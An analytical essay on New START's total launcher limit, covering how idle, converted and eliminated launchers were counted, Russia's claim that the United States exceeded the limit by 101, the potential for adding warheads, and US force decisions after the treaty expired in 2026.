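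Since the treaty allowed only 18 inspections a year, each side could inspect only a sample of the other's launchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a country declares 50 silos empty but secretly keeps missiles in ten of them, and inspectors look into one silo at random on each of five visits. The chance of finding a missile is one in five on any visit and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, over all five. If only one silo holds a missile, the chance over five visits is about 10 per cent. Such inspections are far more likely to expose a large hidden force than a single missile, and a single missile would be only a small break-out.

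The public could see much less than the two governments. Each government could publish the other's totals under the three limits, but not the other's facility coordinates or weapon identifiers unless both agreed. Each could also release figures about its own forces. Outsiders could therefore learn that the United States had 58 nondeployed ICBM launchers in September 2022, but they could not tell from the published totals which silos were empty.

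### The American force against both limits

The American force used nearly all of these rules at once. With 400 ICBMs in silos and two submarines in overhaul, the United States could have 640 deployed missiles, which left room for 60 deployed bombers under the limit of 700. Its silos, test launchers and submarine tubes totaled 734, which left room for 66 bombers, deployed or nondeployed, under the limit of 800. A force that filled both limits would therefore have had 60 deployed bombers and six nondeployed ones.

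| Weapon | Deployed and nondeployed | Deployed | Nondeployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 454 | 400 | 54 |
| Submarine tubes | 280 | 240 | 40 |
| Bombers | 66 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 800 | 700 | 100 |

In the last column, 50 silos and 40 submarine tubes were nondeployed because they were empty, and four launchers because they were for testing. To count as nondeployed, the six bombers had to be test aircraft or be at repair or production facilities.

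The nondeployed items would not all have been equally useful for a break-out. The 40 tubes could take missiles only after the two submarines left the shipyard, and the empty silos would probably have needed years of work. A bomber near the end of its repairs might have been ready much sooner, but only six bombers were nondeployed. The total limit therefore allowed 100 nondeployed items in this force, but the United States could not have used all of them at short notice.

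It also left almost no room for more bombers to be out of service if the United States wanted to keep 60 deployed. With 66 in all, a seventh bomber at a repair plant would have reduced the deployed number to 59. The actual force in September 2022 had the same total number of launchers and bombers, but four fewer ICBMs, 20 fewer SLBMs and 17 fewer bombers were deployed.

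## How a launcher left the total, and the dispute over 101 American launchers

A launcher still counted toward the limit of 800 after a country unloaded its missile, so it could lower its total only by eliminating or converting a launcher or bomber. The United States converted 56 submarine tubes and 41 bombers to remove them from its count, but Russia refused to accept their removal.

Idle launchers counted toward the 800, but converted and eliminated ones did not. An idle launcher (nondeployed, in the treaty's language) is usually one without a missile. It is unaltered, and a crew can load it again. A converted launcher has lost something it needs to fire a missile. A converted bomber can still fly and drop ordinary bombs, but it should no longer be able to use nuclear weapons. An eliminated launcher or bomber no longer works as a strategic weapon. A B-52 at a repair plant was therefore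 idle, a B-52 stripped of its nuclear equipment was converted, and a B-52 with a wing cut off was eliminated.

The treaty also used "conversion" for refitting a launcher to take another type of missile, but that launcher still counted toward the total. A few weapons could leave the count without any planned work. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an item lost in an accident, or damaged so badly that repair was impractical, counted as eliminated. A government could also make an old weapon inoperable and then put it on display.

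### The procedures for silos, tubes and bombers

Part Three of the Protocol set out what the owner had to do in each case and how the other side could check the result.

| Change | What the owner had to do | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate a silo | Use one of two listed methods or devise another | By satellite during the work and for 60 days afterwards; by inspection for 30 days |
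| Eliminate a mobile launcher | Complete a fixed set of steps, with no alternatives | By satellite for up to 60 days; by inspection for 30 days |
| Eliminate a submarine tube | Follow the listed procedures, with no alternatives | By satellite, with the submarine in view for 60 days |
| Convert a submarine tube | Use one of two listed methods or devise another | By inspection at a submarine base for 30 days |
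| Eliminate a bomber | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two | By satellite, with the pieces in view for 60 days |
| Convert a bomber | Use one of two listed methods or devise another | By inspection for 30 days, with the bomber grounded at a viewing site |

Most of the elimination rules were meant to keep the evidence visible. The owner could not level the ground over a destroyed silo until the 60 days had passed or inspectors had finished. The owner also had to cut a bomber somewhere other than at an assembly joint, so that nobody could simply bolt it back together.

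Satellite images can show that a bomber is in two pieces but not that a part is missing from inside a closed submarine tube, so checking a conversion depended much more on inspectors. The two governments had agreed to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where the inspected country could not adequately protect sensitive equipment, so they saw converted tubes at submarine bases.

The owner also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type of weapon to the other side, so that inspectors would recognise the alteration on later items. Converted bombers had to be distinguishable from nuclear ones of the same type, either from above or during an inspection.

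A government that devised its own method had to notify the other side, which could raise questions in the Bilateral Consultative Commission and ask for a demonstration. But the *Article-by-Article Analysis* states that the government did not have to delay the work during these discussions. This American commentary describes no veto for the other side and no way to settle a disagreement about whether a method was good enough.

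The Congressional Research Service calls these rules "far less demanding" than those of START I. They avoided absurdities such as START's continued counting of 96 useless American submarine tubes. The rules were also loosened to reduce costs. Pavel Podvig, who runs the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, understood that Russia itself had complained about the expense of START's procedures.

### What the United States did

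The United States disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines, which took 56 tubes off the count. According to Podvig, workers removed the gas generators, which are part of the mechanism that ejects a missile, and bolted the tube covers shut.

Removing 56 submarine tubes from the count brought the American total exactly to the limit. The United States had 454 ICBM launchers and 66 nuclear bombers, so its total would have been 856 with the original 336 tubes and was 800 with the remaining 280. Retiring two submarines would have removed only 48 tubes. Removing four tubes from each submarine let the United States keep all 14 submarines in service, along with the 50 spare Minuteman silos.

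The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons, though how it did so is less clear. The methods listed in the Protocol included changing the external attachments where pylons are fitted to the aircraft. Podvig, who had no details of the American work, thought the main issue was a socket that connects a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism to equipment inside the bomber. Inspectors can check a socket more easily than they can prove that the equipment behind it is absent.

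The dispute over four "training silos" was different because the United States had not converted them under the treaty. It said they had never been launchers as New START defined the term. The treaty counted a "silo training launcher", which it defined as a full-scale ICBM silo launcher used for training. The American silos were replicas on which crews practised, and the United States argued that a replica unable to launch a missile was not a full-scale launcher.

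The silos were at the three Minuteman bases, with two at F.E. Warren in Wyoming. The United States had reported the same silos as training launchers under START, so Russia had some reason to ask what had changed. Besides affecting the total of 800, the label may have mattered for a separate limit on training launchers at each base. Because the United States had only one type of ICBM left, New START would apparently have allowed only one training launcher at F.E. Warren.

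### How Russia arrived at 901

The Russian Foreign Ministry summarized its case in October 2018, as the Russian state news agency TASS (2018) reported. Put in order, its argument is as follows.

1. Under the Protocol, a conversion must leave a launcher or bomber unable to use the missiles or nuclear arms it was built for, and the other side must be able to confirm the result.
2. Russia could not confirm this for the 56 tubes and 41 bombers.
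3. Those 97 items therefore still counted.
4. The treaty has no category called "training silo", so the four training silos counted too.
5. The American total was therefore 101 above the limit of 800.

The American breakdown for September 2022, when the declared total was again 800, shows where the extra items would fall.

| US weapon | Declared | Disputed | Total on Russia's count |
|---|---|---|---|
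| ICBM launchers | 454 | 4 | 458 |
| Submarine tubes | 280 | 56 | 336 |
| Bombers | 66 | 41 | 107 |
| Total | 800 | 101 | 901 |

Russia accused the United States of exceeding the total limit but not the deployed limit of 700, apparently because the disputed launchers would not have pushed the deployed count past 700. The disputed tubes were empty and so could not have been deployed. The 41 disputed bombers might have been, since a nuclear bomber at an air base counted as deployed by default. The Arms Control Association reports that the United States declared 652 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2018, so adding the 41 bombers would have brought the count to 693. By September the declared figure was 659, and adding them would have brought it to exactly 700.

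The United States had no such slack under the total limit, where a single failed conversion would have put it in violation.

The Protocol does contain the confirmation rule, but the difficulty is what Russia was supposed to be able to confirm. An inspector who finds the gas generator missing and the cover bolted can confirm that the tube cannot launch a missile that day. Russia also wanted assurance about the future, which is a larger demand than confirming that a conversion has taken place. In February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, complained that the United States had stonewalled repeated requests for a verifiable way to rule out conversion back to nuclear use, according to MPR News (2019).

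A failure to confirm a conversion also did not necessarily mean that the item still counted. The Protocol required a method whose results the other side could confirm, but it did not say who would decide when the two sides disagreed. If Russia's doubts were enough to keep an item in the count, Russia could veto every American conversion, but if they had no effect, the confirmation rule did very little.

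### The American reply

According to Podvig, the United States replied that the treaty did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible, and that while the treaty was in force, Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes remained disabled. As he understood it, the United States did not dispute that workers could restore them. *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) also says that the treaty did not require irreversibility, and that the United States insisted it had followed rules Russia had accepted.

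The treaty's distinction between conversion and elimination supports the American reading. Elimination covered items that could never serve again, while conversion covered items that stayed in use. If converted items also had to be impossible to restore, conversion would have been nearly the same as elimination.

The treaty allowed a government to convert a bomber to a non-nuclear role and keep flying it, but an aircraft that can still carry heavy weapons can in principle have its nuclear equipment put back. Podvig wrote that bomber conversions are never truly irreversible. A strict test of irreversibility would therefore have ruled out conversions that the treaty expressly allowed.

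Russia's position has more support in the purpose of the total limit, which is to restrain break-out. For that purpose, it matters how quickly an item could return to service, whatever its legal category. By that measure, a tube that needs a gas generator and its cover opened is closer to an empty launcher than to a scrapped one.

### Podvig's first verdict and his correction

Podvig examined the dispute in April 2018 and at first thought Russia probably had a point about the submarine tubes. He took the confirmation rule to mean that Russia had to agree the procedure worked. He argued that since a restored tube could still hold a missile, it was more like a nondeployed launcher and should have stayed in the count. If the United States wanted to exclude the tubes, it "should pour concrete in them or do something similar".

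A reader then pointed him to the Protocol's procedures for converting a submarine tube, and on 18 April he added a correction. A government could use "any of the procedures" listed there. One was to reduce the tube's height or diameter until it could not hold even the owner's smallest submarine missile, which is roughly what his concrete would have done. Another was to remove the gas generator. He concluded that Russia's point might be weaker than he had thought, though there was "still a point there".

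If the American method for converting the 56 tubes was on the list, both governments had accepted it in principle when they signed the treaty in 2010. Russia could then ask whether workers had really carried it out, but it had much less ground for calling the method itself inadequate. It could still rely on the general requirement that a converted tube be unable to launch a missile and that the other side be able to confirm this, whichever method the owner chose.

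A reader commenting on Podvig's post also objected that a method based on removing critical parts is vague, because different launchers have different parts. The tubes for one Russian submarine missile, the RSM-54, have no gas generators, he wrote. Podvig answered that Russia would have to remove something else. The United States could then object to Russia's conversions, as Russia had objected to the American ones.

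Podvig largely agreed with the United States about the training silos, since "full-scale" suggests an ability to launch. He added that the United States should show why silos it had previously declared as training launchers no longer qualified. This looked easy to settle, because F.E. Warren had once offered public tours of its training silo.

### From a reservation to an accusation

The two governments had tried to contain the disagreement before the deadline for meeting the limits. In 2017, according to Podvig, they considered a joint statement agreeing to disagree, but never issued one.

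Russia's first public statements on the matter in 2018 were fairly mild. On 5 February, the day the limits took effect, its Foreign Ministry took note of the American declaration but said that it rested partly on conversions rather than real reductions (TASS). Three weeks later the ministry listed the 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four silos and said it expected a "constructive search" for solutions (TASS, *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*). By April a senior ministry official, Vladimir Ermakov, said the two sides could discuss extending the treaty only when the United States fully complied with it again. In October the ministry called the situation unacceptable.

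Russia also sent the US Congress a letter about the conversions, a step the Federation of American Scientists called unprecedented. The two sides were still discussing the matter in the Bilateral Consultative Commission in 2019. The commission could only help them reach agreement, and Podvig saw no recourse except to persuade Russia to accept the procedure, perhaps with small changes.

Despite Ermakov's condition, Russia accepted the 2021 extension with the dispute still open. The next exchange of data showed the same American total of 800 and a Russian total of 767, both within the limit according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. In May, shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Putin and Biden, the Russian Foreign Ministry repeated its complaint that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were no longer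 nuclear-capable, according to Euronews (2021). The Day's *Russia accuses U.S. of violating nuclear pact ahead of summit* reports that the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called the complaints "concrete and justified", while the United States maintained that it was in full compliance.

The complaint then became part of Russia's case for suspending the treaty. On 8 February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) said the United States should resolve the exclusion of more than 100 weapons before accusing Russia of non-compliance, and argued that the treaty set the balance "to within one weapon". According to TASS, the ministry called the exclusion a flagrant violation in its suspension statement of 21 February and said the United States had denied Russia a reliable check. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* records that the United States categorically denied the Russian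 charges.

Russia's conduct was milder than its language. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) notes that when Russia suspended the treaty, it promised to stay within the numerical limits until the treaty expired. If it believed that the United States was 101 over the total limit, it was offering to observe a limit that it thought the other side had already broken. In September 2025 it proposed keeping the central limits for another year. Russia evidently did not think that the disputed items made the limits worthless, and it may have seen the complaint more as a bargaining point than as a military concern.

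The two governments do not appear to have settled the dispute before the treaty ended. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) accused the United States of "illegitimate steps" that contributed to a material breach. It singled out American missile defence but did not mention the tubes, the bombers or any agreement about them.

### What reversible conversions do to a total limit

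A limit on total launchers restrains break-out only if launchers removed from the count cannot easily be restored. If a country could restore 97 converted items, it could exceed the deployed limit by up to 197 instead of 100. The four training silos would not add to that number if they could not launch a missile, as the United States said.

The number of warheads the converted launchers could add depends on how they are counted. Ryabkov said in 2019 that in the worst case they could carry 1,286 warheads, enough to take the United States from 1,550 to more than 2,800. Eight warheads for each of 56 missiles and 20 weapons for each of 41 bombers gives 1,268, so he was probably assuming a nearly full load on every missile and bomber. Bombers account for about two-thirds of that total. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, which would reduce the total to 489. At the usual load of four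 or five warheads per Trident missile, the 56 tubes would add only about 250.

Whether a launcher counted toward the 800 did not depend on how quickly it could return to service. The spare Minuteman silos counted even though reloading them would probably have taken years, while a converted tube, which might have taken less time to restore, did not. Podvig thought restoring a tube might not be trivial but did not estimate how long it would take, so the comparison is uncertain. It still shows that legal status was a poor guide to break-out potential, since the owner could in principle supply either the missile missing from a silo or the launching equipment missing from a tube.

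A stricter rule requiring every converted tube to be made too small for a missile would have given Russia a more durable result, but the conversions would have cost the United States more. Applying the same standard to bombers would have meant scrapping aircraft that the air force still wanted for conventional missions.

New START relied on inspections to make up for its looser rule. If a conversion is reversible, one inspection shows only the item's condition that day, so the other side needs to be able to come back. According to Arms Control Today's *Russia Suspends New START*, the two countries stopped on-site inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and could not agree on how to resume them. In August 2022 Russia barred inspections of its own facilities, citing problems with access to American ones. Inspectors therefore could not check the converted tubes and bombers for almost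 the last six of the treaty's fifteen years, partly because of Russia's decisions.

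## What the ceiling changed in practice and what it left unlimited

Between February 2011, when the treaty entered into force, and February 2018, when its limits took effect, the American count of launchers and bombers fell by 324. The 97 disputed tubes and bombers made up less than a third of that reduction. Russia's count fell by 86, while its number of deployed missiles and bombers rose slightly.

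The idle figures in this table are the total minus the deployed number.

| Date | US total | US deployed | US idle | Russian total | Russian deployed | Russian idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,124 | 882 | 242 | 865 | 521 | 344 |
| March 2017 | 820 | 673 | 147 | 816 | 523 | 293 |
| February 2018 | 800 | 652 | 148 | 779 | 527 | 252 |
| September 2021 | 800 | 665 | 135 | 742 | 527 | 215 |
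| March 2022 | 800 | 686 | 114 | 761 | 526 | 235 |
| March 2023 | 800 | 662 | 138 | Not provided | Not provided | Not provided |

The 2011 figures come from *START Counting*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine. *New START 2017* (Kristensen, 2017) gives the figures for March 2017. Kristensen directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists. Russia's figures for February 2018 come from *The New START Treaty: The US-Russia Path to Nuclear Limits* (2026), published by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. TASS reported the American figures for March 2023, which the United States released voluntarily after Russia suspended the treaty and stopped providing its own.

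The two countries' combined number of nondeployed launchers and bombers fell by about a third, from 586 in 2011 to 400 in February 2018, while their combined deployed force fell by only 16 per cent. The nondeployed number then changed little for about three years. Subtracting deployed launchers and bombers from the total in the Federation of American Scientists' combined figures for March 2021 gives 399.

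After the American total settled at 800, the number of nondeployed launchers still moved between 114 and 148. Kristensen attributes an earlier swing of this kind to the loading of the Ohio-class submarines. Between September 2021 and March 2022, the number of deployed launchers rose by 21, about as many as one submarine carries.

### Which limit forced which cuts

When the treaty entered into force, the United States was above all three limits, with 182 too many deployed missiles and bombers, 324 too many deployed and nondeployed launchers and bombers, and 250 too many warheads. Russia was already 179 below the deployed limit and 13 below the warhead limit, so it only had to remove 65 launchers or bombers to meet the limit on deployed and nondeployed launchers.

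The 800-launcher limit, which Russia had asked for, was the only treaty limit that Russia did not already meet. The American negotiators knew this in advance. Rose Gottemoeller told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 2010 that Russia had fewer operational launchers than the United States but would have to eliminate some inactive submarines and ICBM launchers to get down to 800.

Russia later had to reduce its warheads because it had added some in the meantime. Its count reached 1,796 in October 2016, which was lawful because the limits did not yet apply, and fell to 1,444 by February 2018.

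The limit of 800 was the last of the treaty's three limits that the United States met. In March 2017 it had 673 deployed missiles and bombers, 27 below the limit for those, but its total of 820 deployed and nondeployed launchers was still 20 too high. Kristensen's *New START Data* shows that it first reached 800 in the second data release of 2017, after removing nuclear equipment from bombers and disabling more submarine tubes, and declared exactly 800 at every later date in the table. The mix stayed the same too, as the Arms Control Association's numbers of ICBM launchers, submarine tubes and bombers for September 2020 match those the United States declared in September 2022. The United States stayed exactly at the limit for more than five years, so it would probably have kept more launchers without it.

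Russia's total of deployed and nondeployed launchers had fallen to 742 by September 2021, below the limit of 800. The limit had forced Russia to remove old equipment, but by then it was not restricting the size of the Russian force.

One measure of the effect on break-out is how far each country would have exceeded 700 if it had deployed every launcher it owned. Between 2011 and March 2022, the American figure fell from 424 to 100 and the Russian figure from 165 to 61. These are large reductions on paper, but the 2011 figures include many launchers that nobody could have used.

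### Retired equipment and usable forces

By March 2017 the United States had removed 304 launchers and bombers from its total. According to Kristensen, most were "phantom" launchers, which had been retired but still counted because of the equipment they contained. The final numbers are consistent with this. Subtracting the 56 disputed tubes and 41 disputed bombers from the full reduction of 324 leaves 227, or 70 per cent. These may not all have been phantoms, but few can have come from the force the United States was still operating.

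The phantoms probably explain part of the fall in the deployed count as well, since bombers awaiting elimination still counted as deployed.

The United States cut its usable forces by much less than the headline number. It gave up 56 submarine launch tubes, one-sixth of the Navy's total, and the nuclear role of 41 B-52s. Removing 50 Minuteman missiles from their silos lowered only the deployed count.

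Russia's entire net reduction came from nondeployed launchers, which fell by 92 between 2011 and February 2018 while deployed launchers rose by six. This fits Gottemoeller's description of inactive submarines and launchers, though net totals can hide a lot of replacement, and Russia was bringing new submarines and missiles into service throughout. The public data don't show how many of the remaining nondeployed launchers were fit for use. Kristensen complained in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* (2011) that the two governments published just six numbers, far less information than under START.

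Destroying a disused launcher that has no missile, crew or working equipment removes little break-out potential. There is still a case for requiring it, because the other side can't be sure that an old silo will never hold a missile again, and owners tend to put off demolition, which costs money and brings them nothing. The 97 converted tubes and bombers give a fairer estimate than the destroyed launchers of how much the total limit reduced American break-out potential. Converting them roughly halved the number of launchers the United States could have deployed above the deployed limit, provided that the conversions weren't reversed.

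The ceiling also prevented either country from exceeding 800 launchers, but there is little sign that either was about to. In March 2017 Russia could lawfully have deployed another 177 missiles and bombers, but Kristensen judged that its modernisation programme could not produce them before the deadline. The United States had planned a replacement submarine fleet with fewer missile tubes, 192 across 12 Columbia-class boats.

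### Spare missiles

New START tracked stored missiles but did not cap them. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States had 397 deployed Minuteman missiles and 261 nondeployed ones in September 2020. It counted 454 ICBM launchers, of which 57 had no deployed missile, including some used for testing. It therefore had more than four nondeployed missiles for each of those 57 launchers.

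These numbers support the negotiators' decision to limit launchers. The cap on launchers slowed the United States down, but a modest cap on stored missiles would not have, because the country had far more spare ICBMs than launchers to put them in.

Such a force also normally needs a large stock of undeployed missiles. The Air Force launches several Minuteman missiles a year in tests and has to keep others as spares. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Air Force plans to buy 659 of the new Sentinel missiles and deploy 400, which leaves 259 for tests and spares, almost the same reserve as today. The Minuteman stock is also under more strain than its size suggests. The Sentinel programme is years late, and the Defense Secretary has allowed the Air Force to run fewer tests to save missiles and parts.

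The United States and Russia exchanged 25,017 notifications and carried out 328 inspections before Russia suspended its participation, which helped each country track the other's spare missiles. Since then, either country could have built up its stock of missiles without telling the other.

### Stored warheads and upload

The treaty also did not limit warheads in storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that in early 2026 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile. About 1,770 were deployed, including 300 at bomber bases and 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe. The other 1,930 were in reserve, although the government plans to retire several hundred of them before 2030. In *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance*, the Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2022 that Russia had about half as many strategic warheads in storage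 as the United States.

The number of warheads a country can fire on ballistic missiles is the number of loaded launchers multiplied by the average load. A limit on launchers restrains only the number of launchers. A country at both the 800 limit and the treaty's separate limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers could add only 100, or one-seventh, to its deployed force. However, an American Trident missile carries four or five warheads and has room for eight, and many Minuteman missiles carry one and could carry two or three. Crews can add these warheads, a step known as upload, without changing the launcher count.

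In September 2022, the United States had 220 deployed Trident missiles, which carried 981 warheads but had room for 1,760. It also had 60 empty submarine tubes and 50 spare silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that 800 warheads are available for the Minuteman force, about twice the number deployed.

| Way of adding warheads | Missiles involved | Added at usual loads | Added at full loads |
|---|---|---|---|
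| Loading the spare silos | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| Loading the empty submarine tubes | 60 | 270 | 480 |
| Upload of deployed Minuteman missiles | 400 | None | About 400 |
| Upload of deployed Trident missiles | 220 | None | 779 |

Filling every spare silo and tube with missiles carrying the usual number of warheads would have added 320 warheads. Loading more warheads onto the missiles already deployed could have added nearly 1,180, more than three times as many. Even with three warheads in each newly filled silo and eight in each newly filled tube, the spare launchers would have added 630, a little over half as many as the deployed missiles could have.

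The two routes also draw on the same stock of warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that up to 1,920 belong to the submarine force. If the Navy had filled its 220 deployed missiles, it would have had only about 160 warheads left for the 60 empty tubes. If the Air Force had put 800 warheads on its deployed Minuteman missiles, it would have had none left for the spare silos. Idle launchers would therefore have added very little to the number of warheads a government could put on its missiles. It might still have wanted them, because spreading the same warheads over more launchers gives an attacker more to destroy.

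(These sums leave out bombers, whose weapons the treaty barely counted. Kristensen and colleagues treat the 300 or so weapons at bomber bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly.)

Russia's record also shows that warhead and launcher numbers are only loosely connected. Between February 2011 and March 2017, its deployed missiles and bombers increased by two while its counted warheads increased by 228. From October 2016 to February 2018, its deployed missiles and bombers increased by 19 while its counted warheads fell by 352. Kristensen attributes the earlier increase in warheads to new Borei-class submarines, so Russia was replacing older weapons rather than preparing a break-out. Still, neither change in warheads would have shown up under a limit on launchers.

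Russia's missiles seem to have had less room for extra warheads than American ones. Kristensen notes that Russia emphasised loading its ICBMs with multiple warheads, while the United States had cut its own to one each. *After the New START Treaty* (2025), a fact sheet from the Deep Cuts Commission, an expert project on arms control, describes Russia's potential to add warheads as similar to that of the United States but somewhat smaller.

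New START prohibited a large upload by limiting deployed warheads to 1,550, but this limit was much harder to check from a distance. The Deep Cuts Commission thinks that each country could probably monitor the limits of 700 and 800 by satellite and similar means, but would find it harder to be confident about 1,550 without notifications and inspections. The limit of 800 is surely the easiest of the three to monitor this way, since an observer only has to count launchers and need not know which are loaded. It could therefore outlast the inspections, but it did not limit the number of warheads, which would grow fastest in a break-out.

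The Deep Cuts Commission suggests that a later agreement cover all warheads, including stored ones and shorter-range weapons. It admits that Moscow has shown little interest in limiting shorter-range weapons, and suggests exchanging data on all holdings as a more modest alternative.

### How long each route would take

Officials and researchers have published few estimates of how quickly either country could expand its force, and some figures that look like estimates are deadlines.

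Congress's defence law for fiscal year 2025 authorised the Air Force to restore the nuclear role of its conventional B-52s within 30 days of New START's expiry. In August 2024 an official from the B-52 programme office reportedly said that the Air Force could meet this deadline and that the work would be "relatively easy". This supports Podvig's view that bomber conversions are never really irreversible, though nobody has published how many aircraft the Air Force could finish in a month. According to Kristensen and colleagues, it flies 76 B-52Hs, of which 46 can carry nuclear weapons. That leaves 30 to restore, fewer than the 41 that Russia complained about, which presumably included aircraft no longer in service.

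At the other extreme are the 50 spare silos, which the Federation of American Scientists expected would take several years to reload.

Uploading the submarine force would take somewhere between these, but there is no public figure in days or months. A submarine has to be in port for the work. Patrols average 77 days, so most of the boats at sea on a given day would be back within a few months, and warheads could be added gradually as the boats rotated. On land, the work would be more complicated for some missiles. The defence news site TWZ reports that at least some deployed Minuteman missiles would need a different payload bus, the part that carries and releases several warheads.

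There is also no published estimate of how long it would take to reopen the disabled submarine tubes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, looked into how the tubes were disabled and found it hard to get information from the Navy. He calls the work "fairly reversible" in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded just after the treaty ended. His impression agrees with Podvig's, but it is less reliable than a shipyard's estimate would be.

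Building new launchers takes much longer, which was one of the premises of the total limit. The Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine in October 2020 and may not receive it until March 2029. The Air Force expected to spend at least ten months on each Sentinel missile launch site, even before it learned that it would have to rebuild the old silos instead of refurbishing them.

### What the United States did after the limits ended

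The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 removed every legal obstacle to a larger force. If idle and converted launchers were a ready means of break-out, some evidence of this should have appeared in the following months.

An early report, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026), stated on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more missiles onto some submarines. It called them ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, and named no source. The statement could mean that crews had reopened disabled tubes or loaded more missiles into tubes already in use, or it could be a garbled reference to warheads.

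Later testimony makes the first meaning very unlikely. At the end of March Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, described the existing fleet to the Senate Armed Services Committee as "14 Ohio-class boats with 20 tubes" and gave the total as 280, according to 19FortyFive's *More Boomers, Please*. In October Howard (2026), a Navy officer, gave the same number per submarine in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, published in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, which counts 24 tubes as built and 20 still operational. Correll's statement is stronger evidence, because he commands the force and was speaking to the committee that oversees it. Howard could have been relying on an older figure, but she was arguing that the Navy has too few tubes, and reopened ones would have been relevant to her case.

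Semafor's claim could still be true in its second or third sense. The Navy had 60 empty tubes in September 2022, and Kristensen and colleagues report that it finished the class's last refuelling overhaul in February 2023. It could therefore have loaded more missiles without using a disabled tube. Correll's and Howard's figures don't show how many tubes are loaded, or with how many warheads. The disabled tubes probably stayed closed, and any increase in missiles remains unconfirmed.

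The Navy's public plans are to keep its existing tubes in service. The first Ohio-class submarine is due to retire in 2027, and the Columbia class is late. ExchangeMonitor's *STRATCOM* reported that Correll told senators the Navy would extend the service life of existing submarines to bridge the gap. ExchangeMonitor's *Chief of Naval ops details new Ohio SSBN extension strategy* (2026) reported that in May the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said a plan to extend four or five submarines had changed and the Navy would extend one "for sure". Howard calculates that the replacement fleet will have 43 per cent fewer tubes than the Ohio class was designed to have. The cut is 31 per cent when measured against the 280 tubes now in use.

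The Air Force does not appear to have refilled its spare silos either. Kristensen and colleagues still counted 400 loaded silos and 50 empty ones when the treaty expired. In 2025, the Air Force began decommissioning silos to make way for the Sentinel, starting with one at F.E. Warren. Satellite images suggest this silo was probably one of the empty ones.

The defence law's 30-day period for the bombers ended on 7 March 2026. When Kristensen and colleagues wrote, the Air Force had not confirmed that it would use the authority to reconvert them, and it seems not to have announced any reconversion since. Outsiders might eventually notice one, because small external fins distinguish the conventional-only B-52s from the nuclear-capable ones.

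None of the three launcher routes led to a confirmed increase. This is some evidence against the fear that the United States would refill its launchers as soon as it could, but it does not show that the total limit had been unnecessary. The government may not have wanted a larger force yet, or may have been occupied with delayed replacement programmes. Its restraint is also little evidence of how quickly a government that wanted a larger force could act.

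Of the ways to deploy more warheads, uploading stored ones onto existing launchers is the most productive and the one the public would be least likely to detect. Kristensen and colleagues think each country could add several hundred this way. Lewis expected that submarines might leave port with more warheads after the treaty expired, and added that the number might rise without Russia knowing. Without data exchanges, the number of warheads could be almost anywhere between the old level and the limit of the stockpile, even if the number of tubes stayed at 280.

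Russia's behaviour before the treaty expired also supports a cautious conclusion. Russia went three years without inspections or notifications, yet a January 2026 State Department report estimated that it had not significantly exceeded the caps, according to CBS News. Such an estimate is more reliable for launchers than for warheads, for the reasons the Deep Cuts Commission gives.

### Talks on new limits

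President Trump rejected an extension on the day the treaty expired. He called New START badly negotiated and said experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no* (2026). The evening before, the Russian Foreign Ministry had announced that it no longer considered either country bound by the treaty, even by its central limits.

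American and Russian envoys meeting in Abu Dhabi may nonetheless have agreed by handshake to stay within the limits for six months while they began talks, according to a report by the news site Axios that Lewis and Stein discuss. Lewis doubted that this would restrain either government, since without shared definitions or verification each could decide for itself what counted as a deployed weapon. The agreement may still help explain why so little changed in the first half of 2026.

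The arrangement, if it existed, ran for six months from the treaty's expiry to early August, and by then relations had soured. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blamed the end of the treaty on Washington's declared readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", in the wording of Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He presumably meant the stored warheads and spare launchers that had worried Russia's negotiators in 2009. On 5 August Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits and that Washington had refused a dialogue in the current conditions.

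The meeting of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents in Shenzhen on 19 November reopened the subject but produced no numbers. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi Jinping's statement beforehand left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. But Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if it stopped its build-up, which he called "a hard thing" for him to do. China has a little over 600 warheads, and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Equal limits like New START's 700 and 800 would therefore constrain the United States and Russia while leaving China much room to grow.

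## What active and reserve would mean for AI accelerators

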